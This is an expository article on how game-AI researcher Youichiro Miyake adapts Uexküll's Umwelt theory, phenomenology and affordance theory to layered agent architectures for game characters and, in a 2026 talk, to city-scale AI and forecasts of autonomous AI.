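# Youichiro Miyake on Umwelt, Embodiment and the Loop Between Agent and Environment

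## Miyake's work and the ideas he draws on

Youichiro Miyake is a Japanese researcher and developer of artificial intelligence for video games. He argues that an artificial agent needs a perceptual world of its own and a body that ties it to its surroundings. In this field, an agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on them. A game character has a body in the game's world, and its character AI is the software that controls how it perceives, decides and moves. Much of Miyake's argument comes from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) and from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the first-person point of view.

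Miyake has worked on game AI since 2004, as he recounts in *From Digital Game AI to Smart City*, a short article from the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science (UTokyo-IIS). He distinguishes game AI from programs for chess, go and shogi because action, role-playing and online games need software that responds in real time. He became lead AI researcher at the game company Square Enix and lead AI architect of its Final Fantasy XV. The Rakuten Technology Conference (2017) credited him with three books: one on philosophy for AI, a picture book on AI and a guide to making game AI. He later became a specially appointed professor at the University of Tokyo.

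### The Philosophy School

Miyake set out the philosophy in a lecture series, Philosophy School for Artificial Intelligence. Writing as miyayou (2022), in *人工知能の足場として哲学はいかに機能するか* ("How philosophy works as a foothold for artificial intelligence"), he listed the whole programme in slides for a University of Tokyo symposium. The first sequence had an introductory session and then five nights:

- Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology;
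- Uexküll and the Umwelt, the world as it exists for one kind of organism;
- René Descartes and mechanism, the view that bodies work as machines do;
- Jacques Derrida, sensation and *différance*, Derrida's word for the way meaning always differs and is always deferred;
- Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the theory of perception.

A second sequence covered Eastern thought, with nights on the Daoist Zhuangzi, the philosopher Toshihiko Izutsu, Buddhism, Nagarjuna and Zen. The third, in 2018 and 2019, was about society. Its questions included whether people and AI can understand each other and what happiness would be for an AI.

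Miyake says one aim of the series is to get deep into the inside of artificial intelligence, using the human inside as a guide. After "getting deep into" he adds "making" in brackets. He was reading the philosophers in order to build something. Another of his 2022 slides shows how he chose them, tracing a line of thinkers on the relation between body and intelligence: Husserl, Henri Bergson, Uexküll, the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, the psychologist J. J. Gibson and Merleau-Ponty. He calls this line a thin thread that people have seldom told as one story. It does not include Descartes or Derrida, although each has a night in the lectures.

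### Umwelt and surroundings

Uexküll was an Estonian-born, German-speaking physiologist. Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, recounts that he began studying the nervous systems of frogs in 1891, then those of squid and sea urchins, still convinced that mechanical principles could explain what he saw. He had given up that conviction by the time he published his first major book, *Umwelt und Innenwelt der Tiere* ("Environment and Inner World of Animals"), in 1909.

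Uexküll's theory rests on a distinction between two German words that are usually translated the same way in English. The *Umgebung* is the physical surroundings, everything an observer can see around an animal. The Umwelt is much smaller. Kirschner (2023), in *The institutional fate of Uexküll's umwelt theory at the University of Hamburg*, defines it as what the animal perceives of its Umgebung together with what its actions affect there. Uexküll called these two halves the *Merkwelt* (perception world) and the *Wirkwelt* (effect world). An Umwelt exists only through perceiving and acting, so two animals in the same meadow can have quite different ones. Von Uexküll (1934), in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, asks the reader to imagine a soap bubble around each creature in the meadow and then to step inside one, where many of the colours disappear and what remains is related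 in new ways.

The Umgebung is not a neutral standard either. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, another translation of the same book, von Uexküll (1934) writes that an animal's surroundings are "nothing else but our own, human environment", so a zoologist who lists everything around a tick is listing the contents of a human Umwelt.

Miyake's Japanese term for Umwelt, *kansekai*, reflects some of this history. In *人と環境の関わりについて* ("On the relation between people and the environment"), Toshitaka Hidaka (日髙) argues that older translators missed Uexküll's point when they wrote *kankyō sekai*, "environmental world". *Umgebung* means roughly what is given around an organism, whereas Uexküll was describing a world that each animal builds by giving meaning to things. Hidaka adds that architects and town planners, who say they create environments, in fact create Umwelten.

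### The tick

Uexküll's best-known example is the female tick. After mating, she climbs to the tip of a twig. She has no eyes, so her light-sensitive skin guides her up. There she waits, deaf as well as blind, until a mammal passes underneath. The skin glands of all mammals give off butyric acid, and she lets go when she smells it. If she lands on something cold, she has missed her prey and must climb again. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, bores in and pumps herself full of blood. She then drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

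Uexküll also cites experiments with artificial membranes, in which ticks drank any fluid so long as the temperature was right. A tick has no sense of taste, so blood as such plays no part in her Umwelt. Neither do the shape, colour and species by which a human would describe the mammal. In a passage that Bauhaus-Universität Weimar reproduces, Uexküll reduces her whole world to "three receptor cues and three effector cues". He thought that every animal fits its own world equally completely, and that a simple world suits a simple animal, so he did not consider the tick defective.

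### The functional circle

Uexküll's name for the loop that joins perception to action is the *Funktionskreis*, or functional circle. Schmieg, in *Die Systematik der Umwelt* ("The Systematics of the Umwelt"), notes that in the 1921 edition of *Umwelt und Innenwelt der Tiere* a chapter on the functional circle took the place of the 1909 chapter on the reflex. A reflex runs one way, from stimulus to movement. The circle comes back to where it started, in stages that Kirschner sets out:

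1. An object sends out stimuli that the animal's sense organs can receive. Uexküll calls the object a carrier of perception marks, a perception mark being a feature the animal can notice.
2. The sense organs turn the stimuli into nervous excitation, and a network of sensory nerves carries it inward.
3. Inside the animal, in its *Innenwelt* or inner world, the sensory network connects to a second network, which governs movement.
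4. The second network drives the effectors, that is, the muscles and the limbs or mouthparts they move.
5. The effectors act on the object, which is now a carrier of effect marks, the features the animal can do something to. It is the same object that sent out the stimuli.

The last stage closes the loop, since the action changes what the animal will perceive next. Pirates and Revolutionaries' *Summary of A Stroll through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (2016) traces the tick's first circle from butyric acid to the drop to contact with hair. The touch of hair cancels the smell and starts her crawling. The warmth of bare skin ends the crawling and starts her boring into it. Each action brings on the cue for the next, and the tick never needs a plan of the whole sequence or a picture of the mammal.

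Uexküll sorted the circles by what the object means to the animal: prey or food, enemy, sexual partner, and the medium in which the animal lives and moves. Schmieg explains that in the first three, successful behaviour removes the object from the Umwelt. The animal eats the prey, escapes the enemy or is sexually satisfied, and the object falls below the threshold of stimulation. Von Uexküll (1926) insists in *Theoretical Biology* that every circle is in principle closed, even when the animal has little evidence of the object. A smell or a slight movement is enough to stand for an enemy, provided that it leads to flight or defence.

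### The counterworld

Uexküll found a *Gegenwelt*, or counterworld, between perception and action in animals with more complex brains. This is an inner picture of the surroundings that the nervous system builds and the animal responds to. In the 1921 passages that Schmieg quotes, Uexküll says that higher brains mirror a piece of reality in the spatial relations of their own parts. This mirror reproduces some spatial relations "in very simplified form", and it belongs to the animal's own organisation.

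The counterworld consists of schemata, nervous structures that each stand for a type of object. Chien (2004), in *Schema as both the key to and the puzzle of life*, translates Uexküll's 1909 claim that an animal distinguishes exactly as many types of object as it has schemata. Early on, Uexküll also wrote as if a schema reflected its object faithfully, but by 1920 he held that it only summarized the object's most important parts, as exactly as the particular animal required.

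Uexküll concluded in the 1921 book that a higher animal flees from an image of its enemy that has arisen inside it, rather than from the stimuli the enemy sends out. Chien reports the more general idea that an animal reacts to the mirrored image of an object. An animal with a counterworld can respond to a whole object at a place, whereas the tick responds to one cue at a time and has nothing inside it that corresponds to a mammal.

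The philosopher Ernst Cassirer complained in his notes that Uexküll had conceived the schema too narrowly, as a spatial image. Some recent psychologists in Gibson's tradition reject the Umwelt altogether, because they reject the idea that an animal deals with things through inner copies of the world.

### Against the machine theory

Uexküll did not intend this as a description of a mechanism. He opens the 1934 book by telling readers who think living things are only machines to give up hope of glimpsing an Umwelt. He argues that machines, such as telescopes and locomotives, are aids that somebody uses to perceive or act. In his view, biologists who treat an animal as a bundle of such aids have left out the subject that uses them.

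He then presents an argument about the tick between a physiologist and a biologist. The physiologist finds sense organs, muscles and nerves connecting them, and concludes that the animal works by reflexes, with no operator. The biologist replies that there is an operator in every cell. Uexküll bases this reply on the work of the physiologist Johannes Müller. A muscle responds to any stimulus by contracting, and the optic nerve gives a sensation of light whether it is stimulated by light, pressure or an electric current. The clapper of a bell, by contrast, rings only if something swings it, and responds to other stimuli like any piece of metal. Uexküll concludes that each living cell perceives and acts in its own right.

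This is a weak argument for so large a conclusion, since an electric switch also turns many kinds of push into a single effect without perceiving anything. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, traces part of Uexküll's confidence to the embryologist Hans Driesch, who cut early sea urchin embryos in half and saw each half grow into a complete animal. Driesch and Uexküll both took the result as proof that animals are not machines. Uexküll also rejected Darwin. In 1935, when his Hamburg institute was close to closure, he wrote to the Reich education ministry that the mechanical view of life was a danger to the Third Reich. Kirschner thinks he wrote to save the institute and probably not out of conviction, but Feiten notes that he had already ended a 1933 book on the state by praising Hitler.

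Engineers and philosophers have borrowed the Umwelt anyway. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls it an engineering concept and compares it to the list of situations that a bank of lifts has to distinguish. Another philosopher, Andy Clark, found a striking likeness between the world of the tick and that of a robot called Herbert, and later wrote that a simple robot could have an Umwelt without experiencing anything. Feiten objects that for Uexküll, having an Umwelt and experiencing it are the same thing. He distinguishes a thin use of the word, for the subset of physical features that an organism can detect and act on, from a full use, for the world of experience that the organism constructs for itself. Uexküll sometimes uses the word in the thin sense himself, as when he calls the Umwelt a piece cut out of the surroundings, and most later writers have done the same.

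An engineer can build an Umwelt in the thin sense by deciding what a program detects and what it can do. Those decisions alone don't produce an Umwelt in the full sense. Anyone who applies Uexküll's ideas to engineering, including Miyake, must either leave out the experiencing subject, which mattered most to Uexküll, or explain where it will come from.

### Intentionality, the body and affordance

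Miyake looks to phenomenology for an account of the subject. Husserl's central idea is intentionality, which means that perceiving or thinking is always directed at something. A person in front of a house receives light from one wall but perceives a house, with a back and sides that are out of view. A stream of sensor readings is not in itself directed at anything, and a designer who wants an agent to perceive *things* has to account for this difference.

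Miyake compares Descartes and Husserl side by side in his slides. Descartes doubts everything, falls back on the thinking self and recovers the world through thought. Husserl also suspends judgement about the world and goes back to the subject, but Miyake's column for him ends with the world of everyday life. Miyake doesn't spell out on the slide what follows for AI, but it is reasonable to infer that an agent modelled on Descartes's account would start as a reasoner and acquire a world afterwards, while one modelled on Husserl's would deal with things from the start.

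Merleau-Ponty adds the body, arguing in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that we perceive through a body that can act, so consciousness is first a matter of "I can" and only later of "I think". A stair looks climbable to someone whose legs can climb it. A blind man used to his cane feels the pavement at its tip and no longer notices the handle in his palm. If this is right, designers can't complete an agent's perception before giving it a body, because what the agent perceives depends on what its body can do. Merleau-Ponty also wrote critically about Uexküll's work.

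Gibson used the term "affordance" for a possible action that the surroundings offer an animal. Firm ground affords standing, a gap affords passage and a hole affords hiding. Affordances depend on the animal, since the surface of a pond supports a water strider but not a horse. This sounds close to Uexküll's view that an animal perceives objects directly in terms of what it can do with them, and Feiten traces a line of influence from Uexküll through Gestalt psychology to Gibson. But Gibson held that all animals share one environment, whose affordances exist whether or not anyone perceives them, while Uexküll held that each subject constructs its own world and cannot enter another's. Miyake nevertheless puts an equals sign between the functional circle and affordance on one of his slides. The equation holds only for what the two ideas share, which is the link between perceiving a thing and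 being able to act on it.

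## The lectures: turning Uexküll's circle into an agent design

In January 2019 Miyake lectured at Digital Hollywood, a Tokyo school for digital media. He posted the slides as *デジハリ講義 第7回「人工知能と哲学」* ("Digital Hollywood lecture 7: AI and philosophy") (miyayou, 2019). They lead from Uexküll's drawings of an animal's nervous system to a design for a game character's software. Three years later he reused most of the diagrams at the University of Tokyo and added to some of them. Many of the slides have only a diagram and a line of text, so readers have to infer some of the steps between slides.

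### From nerves to software modules

The 2019 lecture starts from the functional circle as it appears in the Japanese translation of Uexküll's 1921 edition. Miyake adds a caption to the central network of nerves, which he describes as sorting incoming excitations to determine what the animal is perceiving. He then quotes Uexküll on the counterworld. In an animal that has one, stimuli no longer pass directly to the motor nerves, which receive all their excitation from a new field in between. The counterworld exerts a strong pull on the receptors, and their older, direct connections fade.

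Programmers can likewise let sensor data trigger an action directly, or have it update an internal model that the program uses to choose its actions. Miyake's next slides show the second option, in an agent architecture that forms a loop with the environment. The pairs below match parts by their positions in the two diagrams.

| Uexküll's circle | Miyake's agent architecture |
|---|---|
| Object | Object or phenomenon that affects the agent and that the agent affects |
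| Receptors | Sensors, as part of the body |
| Central network and counterworld | Formation of recognition; memory |
| (no separate part) | Decision-making modules |
| Motor network | Composition of movement |
| Effectors | Body control and effectors |

The decision modules are the largest addition. Uexküll's tick never weighs one action against another, whereas a game character often has several things it could do.

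In the abstract of a Tokyo talk in February 2017, reproduced in Synced's *Awareness and Consciousness of Game Character in Digital Game World*, Miyake writes that the architecture is based on the agent architecture of robotics. He traces such models for game characters back to one made by a group at the MIT Media Lab in 2000. Uexküll therefore gave him a way to interpret a design that game programmers already had, rather than the design itself. Any practical effect of Uexküll's ideas has to show in what programmers put inside the modules.

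### Layers of abstraction

A second diagram divides the inside of the agent into layers. Physical information enters through the sensors and becomes more abstract as it rises. Each layer makes its own decisions, which pass back down through steps Miyake labels "reduction" until they reach the effectors as movement. The layers share a blackboard, the AI term for a common store where modules post their results and read each other's.

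In an example that is not Miyake's, a guard in a game notices an intruder. The lowest layer represents the intruder as a moving shape at some distance, a higher layer as an armed person, and the top layer as a threat to the gate. When the top layer decides to defend the gate, the layers below turn that decision into a choice of position, then a path, and finally footsteps. If a stone flies at the guard's head, the lowest layer can make him duck before the top layer has reached a decision.

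The diagram shows an image of the same object on every layer, and Miyake labels the lowest one "Umwelt". In the 2022 slides, miyayou puts logical thinking at one end of a similar diagram and "ecological reflex (= Umwelt)" at the other. This use of the word is narrower than Uexküll's, which also covers the objects that a complex brain distinguishes. It also brings back the reflex, which Uexküll's circle had replaced. Miyake reserves the word for the part of the agent most tightly coupled to its surroundings, where even a clever character resembles the tick. Another 2022 slide labels the layers "neural net" and "symbolism", presumably referring to the lower and upper ones respectively.

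Miyake also published the layered model in *A Multilayered Model for Artificial Intelligence of Game Characters as Agent Architecture* (2016), which presents it as an overall picture of what many game programmers had developed over twenty years. Its four references include two works on blackboards and artificial creatures by Damian Isla, Bruce Blumberg and colleagues, and Uexküll's 1934 book.

In both lectures, Miyake claims that the flow of information through the layers creates a flow of intentionality. He also writes that a designer can explicitly introduce inner objects as things that exist in the same way as outer ones. The idea has some force, because a character's higher-level image of a wall can include the sheltered spot behind it, which no sensor has detected, much as Husserl's observer sees a house as having a back that is out of view. The image also has a causal connection to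 the wall. The philosopher John Searle found no such connection in purely computational AI and concluded that it lacked intentionality. But a thermostat's reading is also causally connected to the room, and few people would say that the thermostat perceives the room. The layers explain how a program keeps track of an object, but not whether the object appears to anyone.

### The body in the diagram

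The most formal part of the lectures is a diagram with a body S and an object O. An arrow *f* stands for action and an arrow *p* for sensing, and together they form a small functional circle. The body and the object each have a representation, R, on the layer above. The object's is an image O′, and the body's is an image S′, which Miyake equates with the self. These images have their own action *f′* and sensing *p′*. The pattern repeats with O″ and S″, and Miyake concludes in English that "'Self' is a sequence of selfs", just as an object is a sequence of objects.

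He illustrates this with existing games. One example comes from a 2005 talk by Isla on Halo 2, in which characters can use vehicles. Two labels on the slide read "vector to move" and "vector to enter". In the ground layer, a body is next to a car. One layer up, the car's image includes the directions in which a character can push it or get in. These directions help only a character that also represents where its own body is, which is probably why the diagram repeats S as well as O.

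The letters are only labels, but they can be made more precise. If *f* is a push, a useful image should satisfy R(*f*(O)) = *f′*(R(O)), which means that imagining the push should give the same result as pushing the car and then looking at it. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik similarly suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions there. Ziemke and Sharkey (2001) point out in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* that Craik's model is much closer to a mirror than Uexküll's counterworld was. For a counterworld, the equation has to hold only for the features of the car that matter to this particular body.

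Miyake also describes how an agent could form an image of its body. The controller sends a command to the limbs and keeps a copy, known in neuroscience as an efference copy. The agent can then compare this copy with feedback from the limbs. To show the difference this makes to people, he quotes a Japanese book on the social brain. Someone who reaches for a coffee cup feels both that the arm is theirs and that they moved it. If somebody bumps into them and the arm swings, they still feel that the arm is theirs, but not that they moved it. A character with the same mechanism could tell whether it had taken a step or been pushed.

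Miyake's design for turning decisions into movement draws more on the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein than on Uexküll. Bernstein described four levels of movement: muscle tone, rhythmic coordination of the joints, adjustment of movement to the surrounding space, and whole actions such as shaving. The higher levels use the lower ones, which run automatically in the background. Miyake applies this to animation with a leading level that holds the intention and a template of the motion, and a background level that holds the animation data and adapts it to the surroundings.

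### Doors, levers and rocks

A character also needs facts about particular things. In the 2019 lecture, Miyake gives sample entries for a door, a lever and a car. The lever's entry records its position, that a character can pull it (marked "affordance"), and that pulling it opens the door (marked "rule"). A program can build plans from such entries. Miyake's example is the shooter F.E.A.R., whose characters plan backwards. To kill a target, a character must attack; to attack, it needs a loaded weapon; to load a weapon, it must have one; and it can pick one up without any further condition. Miyake calls these representations the footholds of thought, and warns that nobody can build thought high on unstable ones.

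On a slide from the 2019 lecture, Miyake equated the functional circle with affordance and asked why people use different words for the same thing. In 2022 he repeated the question and added knowledge representation as a third term. The table on the slide is translated below.

| | Origin | Discipline | Level | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional circle | Living things | Biology | Primitive | Physiology, anatomy, ecology |
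| Affordance | Humans | Psychology | Cognition | Ecological psychology |
| Knowledge representation | AI | Artificial intelligence | Intelligence | Engineering |

His entry for a rock records, in effect, that the object is a rock, that a character cannot move it, and that a character can hide at a point beside it. In Gibson's terms, the rock affords hiding but not pushing. In Uexküll's terms, it has a feature the character can notice and a feature the character can act on. Hiding behind the rock also closes the circle, because the character then no longer sees the enemy. The entry leaves out the rock's colour and mineral content, much as the tick's world leaves out the shape of the mammal.

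The entry doesn't specify whose body it applies to. Suppose the rock is one metre high (this example is not Miyake's). A soldier who crouches to 90 centimetres can hide behind it, but a four-metre giant cannot. The giant may well be able to roll it away too, which would make both facts in the entry false for him. "Can hide here" describes a relation between a rock and a body, and it looks like a plain fact about the rock only because its author had one size of character in mind. Ziemke and Sharkey make the same point with a chair. An AI program might store it as something to sit or stand on, but this would be meaningless for a robot on wheels.

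They take the example from a discussion of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was, to their knowledge, the first AI researcher to draw directly on Uexküll. Brooks used Uexküll to attack knowledge representation. He argued that the descriptions inside AI programs came from human introspection, whereas each kind of robot, with its own sensors, would have its own perceptual world. Miyake therefore equates the functional circle with knowledge representation, which Brooks had used Uexküll to argue against. The two positions are compatible only if the entries describe the world as it is for the character's body.

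Some rules for designers follow from all this, though the list is an inference from the slides and not Miyake's own:

- Describe an object by what a particular body can do with it, and revise the description when the body changes.
- Wherever the character has an image of an object, give it an image of its own body too.
- Keep abstract images connected to something the sensors can check.
- Return the result of every action through the sensors, so that the character finds out when the door has stayed shut.
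- Let the lower layers act quickly by themselves, within limits that the higher layers set.

### Whose world is it?

A designer writes the entry for the rock, so the world it describes may be the designer's. Uexküll would have agreed. Ziemke and Sharkey report his view that machines act according to their designers' plans, whereas organisms *are* acting plans. Hayanagi (2026), in *Technology in Umwelt Theory*, highlights Uexküll's 1921 statement that living things inhabit an Umwelt that is "their own work". Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, concludes that robots are only partly situated in their surroundings, because they don't experience an Umwelt in the full sense.

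Learning can reduce how much of an agent's behaviour the designer decides. Miyake's 2019 slides include a fighting-game character that is rewarded for the damage it does, and simulated moon landers that start far off target and get closer over 35 generations. According to Ziemke and Sharkey, a robot that adapts in such ways can determine for itself which stimuli to respond to, and its builders may not be able to interpret its internal signs. The builders still set the task and judge the result. Ziemke and Sharkey also discuss a robot that steers towards a male cricket's song, as a female cricket does to find a mate, although the robot has no need for a mate.

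Miyake's best reply would be that animals don't choose their worlds either. The tick, for example, inherited her three cues. Hayanagi insists that the subject in Uexküll's theory does not freely plan its world of meaning, because its body determines how it organises what it meets. A designer could therefore specify the body and let the world follow from it. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) offers a mathematical version of this idea. It starts from the loop between sensors and movement and defines the Umwelt by what can affect the agent and what the agent can affect. In *Constructing the Umwelt* (2025), a driving system builds a sparse set of signs that matter for its decisions instead of reconstructing the whole scene, and neither this method nor the 2016 one requires anyone to write an entry for each rock.

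This design gives a character a world specific to it but no stake in that world, and people disagree about how much that matters. *The Relevance of Umwelt Theory in Embodied Artificial Intelligence Research* (Yazıcı, 2018) contrasts Ricardo Gudwin, who holds that a robot's sensor data are enough for an Umwelt, with Winfried Nöth, who notes that a designer has to supply the meaning of what a robot does. Gudwin is right if "Umwelt" means only a world specific to the robot, but the full sense of the word also requires that this world matter to the robot, which supports Nöth. Miyake seems aware of the gap, since he asks in the same lecture how to give an AI desires.

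### Uexküll against Gibson

The equals signs also join Gibson's one shared environment to Uexküll's separately constructed worlds. The psychologists Edward Baggs and Anthony Chemero tried to reconcile the two by treating an Umwelt as a subset of the physical world, seen from one animal's point of view. Feiten replies that this cannot work on their own terms. They hold that the physical world contains no meaning, so no subset of it can contain meaning either, and the animal has to construct it.

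Miyake can answer that a game has room for both theories. The level is stored once, as a shared world in which the rock has a definite height, while each character's memory is a separate world built from what that character has sensed and can do. A hiding place can then fit Gibson's theory as part of the level data and Uexküll's as part of the guard's memory. Feiten's argument also loses its force here, because someone has already put meaning into the physical world by tagging the rock. Miyake has some support from another Japanese AI researcher, Nakashima, who thinks Uexküll and Gibson were making essentially the same claim. But in *Embodiment of an Agent as the Umwelt* (2012), Nakashima also objects that if the environment only offers and the agent only picks up, the theory cannot describe how their interaction changes when the agent changes.

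Knowledge representation is the hardest of the three terms to defend. A stored entry is the kind of internal representation that Gibson's followers reject, and an entry that a character never uses completes no functional circle. The slide is safer to read as instructions for recording an affordance for a particular body in a form that a program can use to complete a circle.

### Where the agent ends

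On a 2019 slide, Miyake defines agent architecture as thinking of the world and intelligence separately. Nakashima regards this division as the original mistake. He argues that intelligence lies in the interaction between agent and environment, and that this interaction is the Umwelt. A person driving a car has a different embodiment from the same person on foot, and therefore a different Umwelt. He also points out that the arrows in Uexküll's circle begin and end at the object, while engineers like to draw a flow from input to output inside the agent.

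He applies this to the tick. An engineer could build a tick from Brooks's layered behaviours, he says, but it would only imitate the results. It would lack what he calls "design", the choice of what to see in the environment and what to act on, which he believes only an evolutionary process can supply. This is a serious challenge to Miyake, whose architecture leaves that choice to the developer.

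Miyake's slides contain part of an answer. He separates world and intelligence, then immediately draws the object back in, with arrows for influence in both directions, so the separation looks like a programmer's way of dividing up the work. In the 2022 talk he goes further and writes that the self is made together with the world, more than it thinks about the world. Nakashima accepts that intelligence needs symbols, and doubts that Brooks's method can get beyond insects.

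The 2022 remark is still far from the module diagram, in which the world changes the agent's information but not its sensors or limbs. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly criticizes robotics for often treating the body as an outside constraint on thinking rather than as part of thinking itself. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) suggests how a designer might narrow the gap between the remark and the diagram. Its basic condition for embodiment is that the agent's sensors, decision rule and actuators are themselves part of the environment's state. Ordinary simulated agents meet this condition only formally, but a designer can strengthen it, for instance by making an agent find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. A guard built this way would have a reason to look after its eyes, because their condition would affect what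 it could see of the rock.

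## The 2026 presentation: cities, frames and general intelligence

On 20 May 2026 Miyake gave a talk titled "Agent-based Society" to a Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications study group on how people and digital technology should relate to each other in a future society. In his slides he applies the design of game characters to whole cities, then discusses what AI cannot yet do and when he expects that to change. He never mentions Uexküll, so any connection with the Umwelt lies in the structure of his proposals.

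### The city as an agent

Miyake draws the city as an agent with almost the same parts as the game character in his 2019 lecture.

| Part of the loop | Game character (2019) | City (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Surrounding world | World surrounding the city |
| Sensing | Sensors, as part of the body | The city's sensors |
| Interpretation | Formation of recognition | Formation of recognition |
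| Inner store | Memory | World model and simulation |
| Choice | Decision-making modules | Decision-making |
| Preparing to act | Composition of movement | Composition of orders |
| Acting | Body control and effectors | The city's actors |

Both diagrams show a loop with the environment. A city might sense a traffic jam, change its signals and sense the result. In Uexküll's terms, its world would contain only what its sensors can detect and its actors can affect. A city with traffic counters and no microphones (the example is not Miyake's) would have congestion in its world but no noise.

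Miyake labels the outside *kankyō sekai* in both diagrams. This is the older translation of Umwelt that Hidaka rejected, and Miyake uses *kansekai* for Uexküll's idea in his lectures. He seems to use *kankyō sekai* in the diagrams for surroundings in general.

The biggest change between the two columns is that a character acts by moving its own limbs, while a city acts largely by giving orders to others. On another slide, Miyake arranges AIs for traffic, districts, buildings, roads, squares and crowds in a hierarchy, with people listed alongside drones, robots and digital avatars at the bottom. The labels on the links include monitoring, control, orders, reports and cooperation. Unlike a character's limbs, residents have their own plans and may have good reason to ignore an order.

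Miyake still takes the comparison with a body seriously. In the UTokyo-IIS article, he writes that a smart city's AI understands the internal state of the city "as a body and takes care of it" and also protects the inhabitants from disasters. He imagines similar systems for cities on the Moon and Mars. Caring for the city usually means caring for its inhabitants, as when the AI closes a flooded bridge, but the two can conflict, for instance if the smoothest flow of traffic requires some people to make long detours every day. The 2026 slides also refer to the city's consciousness and its unconscious, but Miyake gives no reason to think that a city would experience anything, so his city has at most an Umwelt in the thin sense.

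The world model begins as a digital twin, a computer model of the city that sensors keep up to date. The AI tries out decisions in the twin, inside a game engine, before it acts. In a more ambitious version, Miyake adds a model that the AI learns through deep learning. The twin comes between sensing and acting, as Uexküll's counterworld does, but it is closer to Craik's small-scale model of reality. A counterworld keeps only what matters to one kind of animal, while Miyake wants his twin to stay synchronised with roads, forests and a university. One slide pairs the deer of Nara with digital deer.

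Miyake also compares the twin to a telescope through which people view the city, and claims that they can grasp reality better this way than by visiting. Uexküll used the telescope as an example of a machine that someone else uses to perceive. Miyake therefore gives the twin two roles in the talk and does not choose between them. In the agent diagram it is the city's own inner picture, but in the telescope comparison the people looking through it are the subjects and the AI is their instrument.

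Most of this is still a proposal. The most concrete part is a model of the area around Tokyo's Shinagawa Station, built in the game engine Unity and described in a 2021 conference paper that Miyake co-wrote. The public 3D data covered only buildings, so the researchers made the roads themselves. They planned to give each road a level of service and let simulated citizens benefit from using it. Miyake presents this as future work and reports no trial of such a system running part of a real city.

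### Reasoning with an imagined body

On one slide, Miyake puts language reasoning next to spatial reasoning. He lists GPT and Gemini, the language models of OpenAI and Google, under language and puts a question mark under space. He defines spatial reasoning as recognising a space by imagining, or simulating, the body in it, and using the result to guide action. He adds that animals do this when they recognise and use a space.

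One possible example, not Miyake's own, is a cat in front of a gap in a fence. The cat needs to know whether it would fit through, not the gap's width in centimetres, and whether it fits depends on its own body as much as on the fence. Merleau-Ponty's "I can" and the body image in Miyake's lectures lead to the same idea. A language model can describe a cat squeezing through a fence without having a body that it could imagine there.

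Masahiko Inami of the University of Tokyo had made a similar point at the meeting. According to the ministry's summary, he argued that ability lies in the interaction between body and environment, so changing the environment matters too.

Miyake's proposals for the city mostly take this second route. A spatial AI would combine prior knowledge, such as a building's plans, with scans and observations, and share the result with every agent in the building as "common ground". He also wants AI inside objects, so that a door or a doorknob can guide the agent that uses it. This would help a delivery robot that has never seen the building, but the robot would have less need to imagine its own body.

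As with the rock in Miyake's 2019 lecture, it also matters whose body the shared map describes. The spatial AI must either have information about the body of every agent it advises or leave each agent to work out for itself whether it can use a staircase.

### Frames and open problems

Miyake uses "frame" for the boundary someone has set for a problem. He claims that almost no AI can leave the frame it receives, whereas people create and change frames flexibly. On his next slide, he writes that AI never creates its own problems, solves only those that people give it, and cannot solve even similar ones. According to the ministry's summary, he attributes this human ability to experience, from which people form new frames.

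A frame resembles an Umwelt in that both determine what can matter to the agent. Uexküll's tick, for example, only ever responds to three cues. But Uexküll held that every subject, including a person, lives inside its own world, so Miyake credits people with more freedom than Uexküll did.

In the slides, Miyake draws AI's present role as a small frame inside a person's larger one. The AI works as an extension of that person. He denies that this is cooperation, since a partner has to remain someone other than oneself.

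Miyake sorts problems on two axes. The first runs from closed to open, depending on whether chance events are involved. The second runs from specialised to comprehensive, depending on whether the situation is completely defined, as it is in precision assembly or route search. He says AI already surpasses people at closed, specialised problems such as image diagnosis, shogi, go and document formatting. Movement, driving, bodily skill and new kinds of art are open and comprehensive, and he says AI "basically" cannot handle them.

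The grid groups Go with image diagnosis, though the two are unlike. Go is closed because its rules fix every legal move. Image diagnosis has no such rules, and a scan can show a disease that was absent from the training data. It looks closed only after somebody has decided which diseases to look for and how to handle unclear results. Miyake's classification therefore depends partly on how people have set up a task. This fits his idea of frames, but it makes the grid a poor guide to how hard a task is.

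He does not think the limit is permanent. Later versions of the grid show the problems that AI will eventually cover, those that people are good at, and a "complete singularity". By "singularity" he means a new stage in the relation between people and AI, rather than runaway growth of machine intelligence.

### Three elements and a forecast

Miyake divides intelligence into three elements:

- **Autonomy:** being aware of oneself in the world and designing suitable learning in one's environment.
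- **Subjecthood:** entering deeply into the world, establishing oneself as the starting point of action, and acting.
- **Intellectual ability:** the set of functions such as inference, learning, thought and decision-making.

Elsewhere in the slides he defines autonomy more loosely. He ranks software from ordinary applications, through intelligent applications and agents, up to autonomous AI, and adds "general-purpose AI" in brackets after the last. He defines an autonomous AI as one that senses, judges and acts by itself. He defines an agent the same way, except that it has a single function.

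On that reading, general AI differs from an agent in breadth, not autonomy. The tick acts without instructions, but nobody would call her a general intelligence. Equating general AI with autonomy is more plausible under the stricter definition in the list, because a system that designs its own learning can expand the range of things it does.

Miyake dates agents to the 1990s and sees rapid progress in them from 2025. He writes that autonomous AI does not exist yet but will advance dramatically in the 2030s. He gives no evidence for the date. He told the meeting that such an AI would set its own frames, act as a subject, change itself and work in teams with people. Another slide seems to link subjecthood with the agents of the 2020s and autonomy with the 2030s, so he may think today's agents already have some subjecthood.

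### The claims against the AI of 2026

The claim that AI cannot solve even similar problems is wrong as a general statement. Miyake names GPT and Gemini in his slides, and each can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, including ones it has never been asked before.

In a sample course he posted in July 2026, miyayou still described AI as able to do only one thing. His examples included the go program AlphaGo, IBM's Watson and robot vacuum cleaners. The description fits AlphaGo and the vacuum cleaners, but not a language model.

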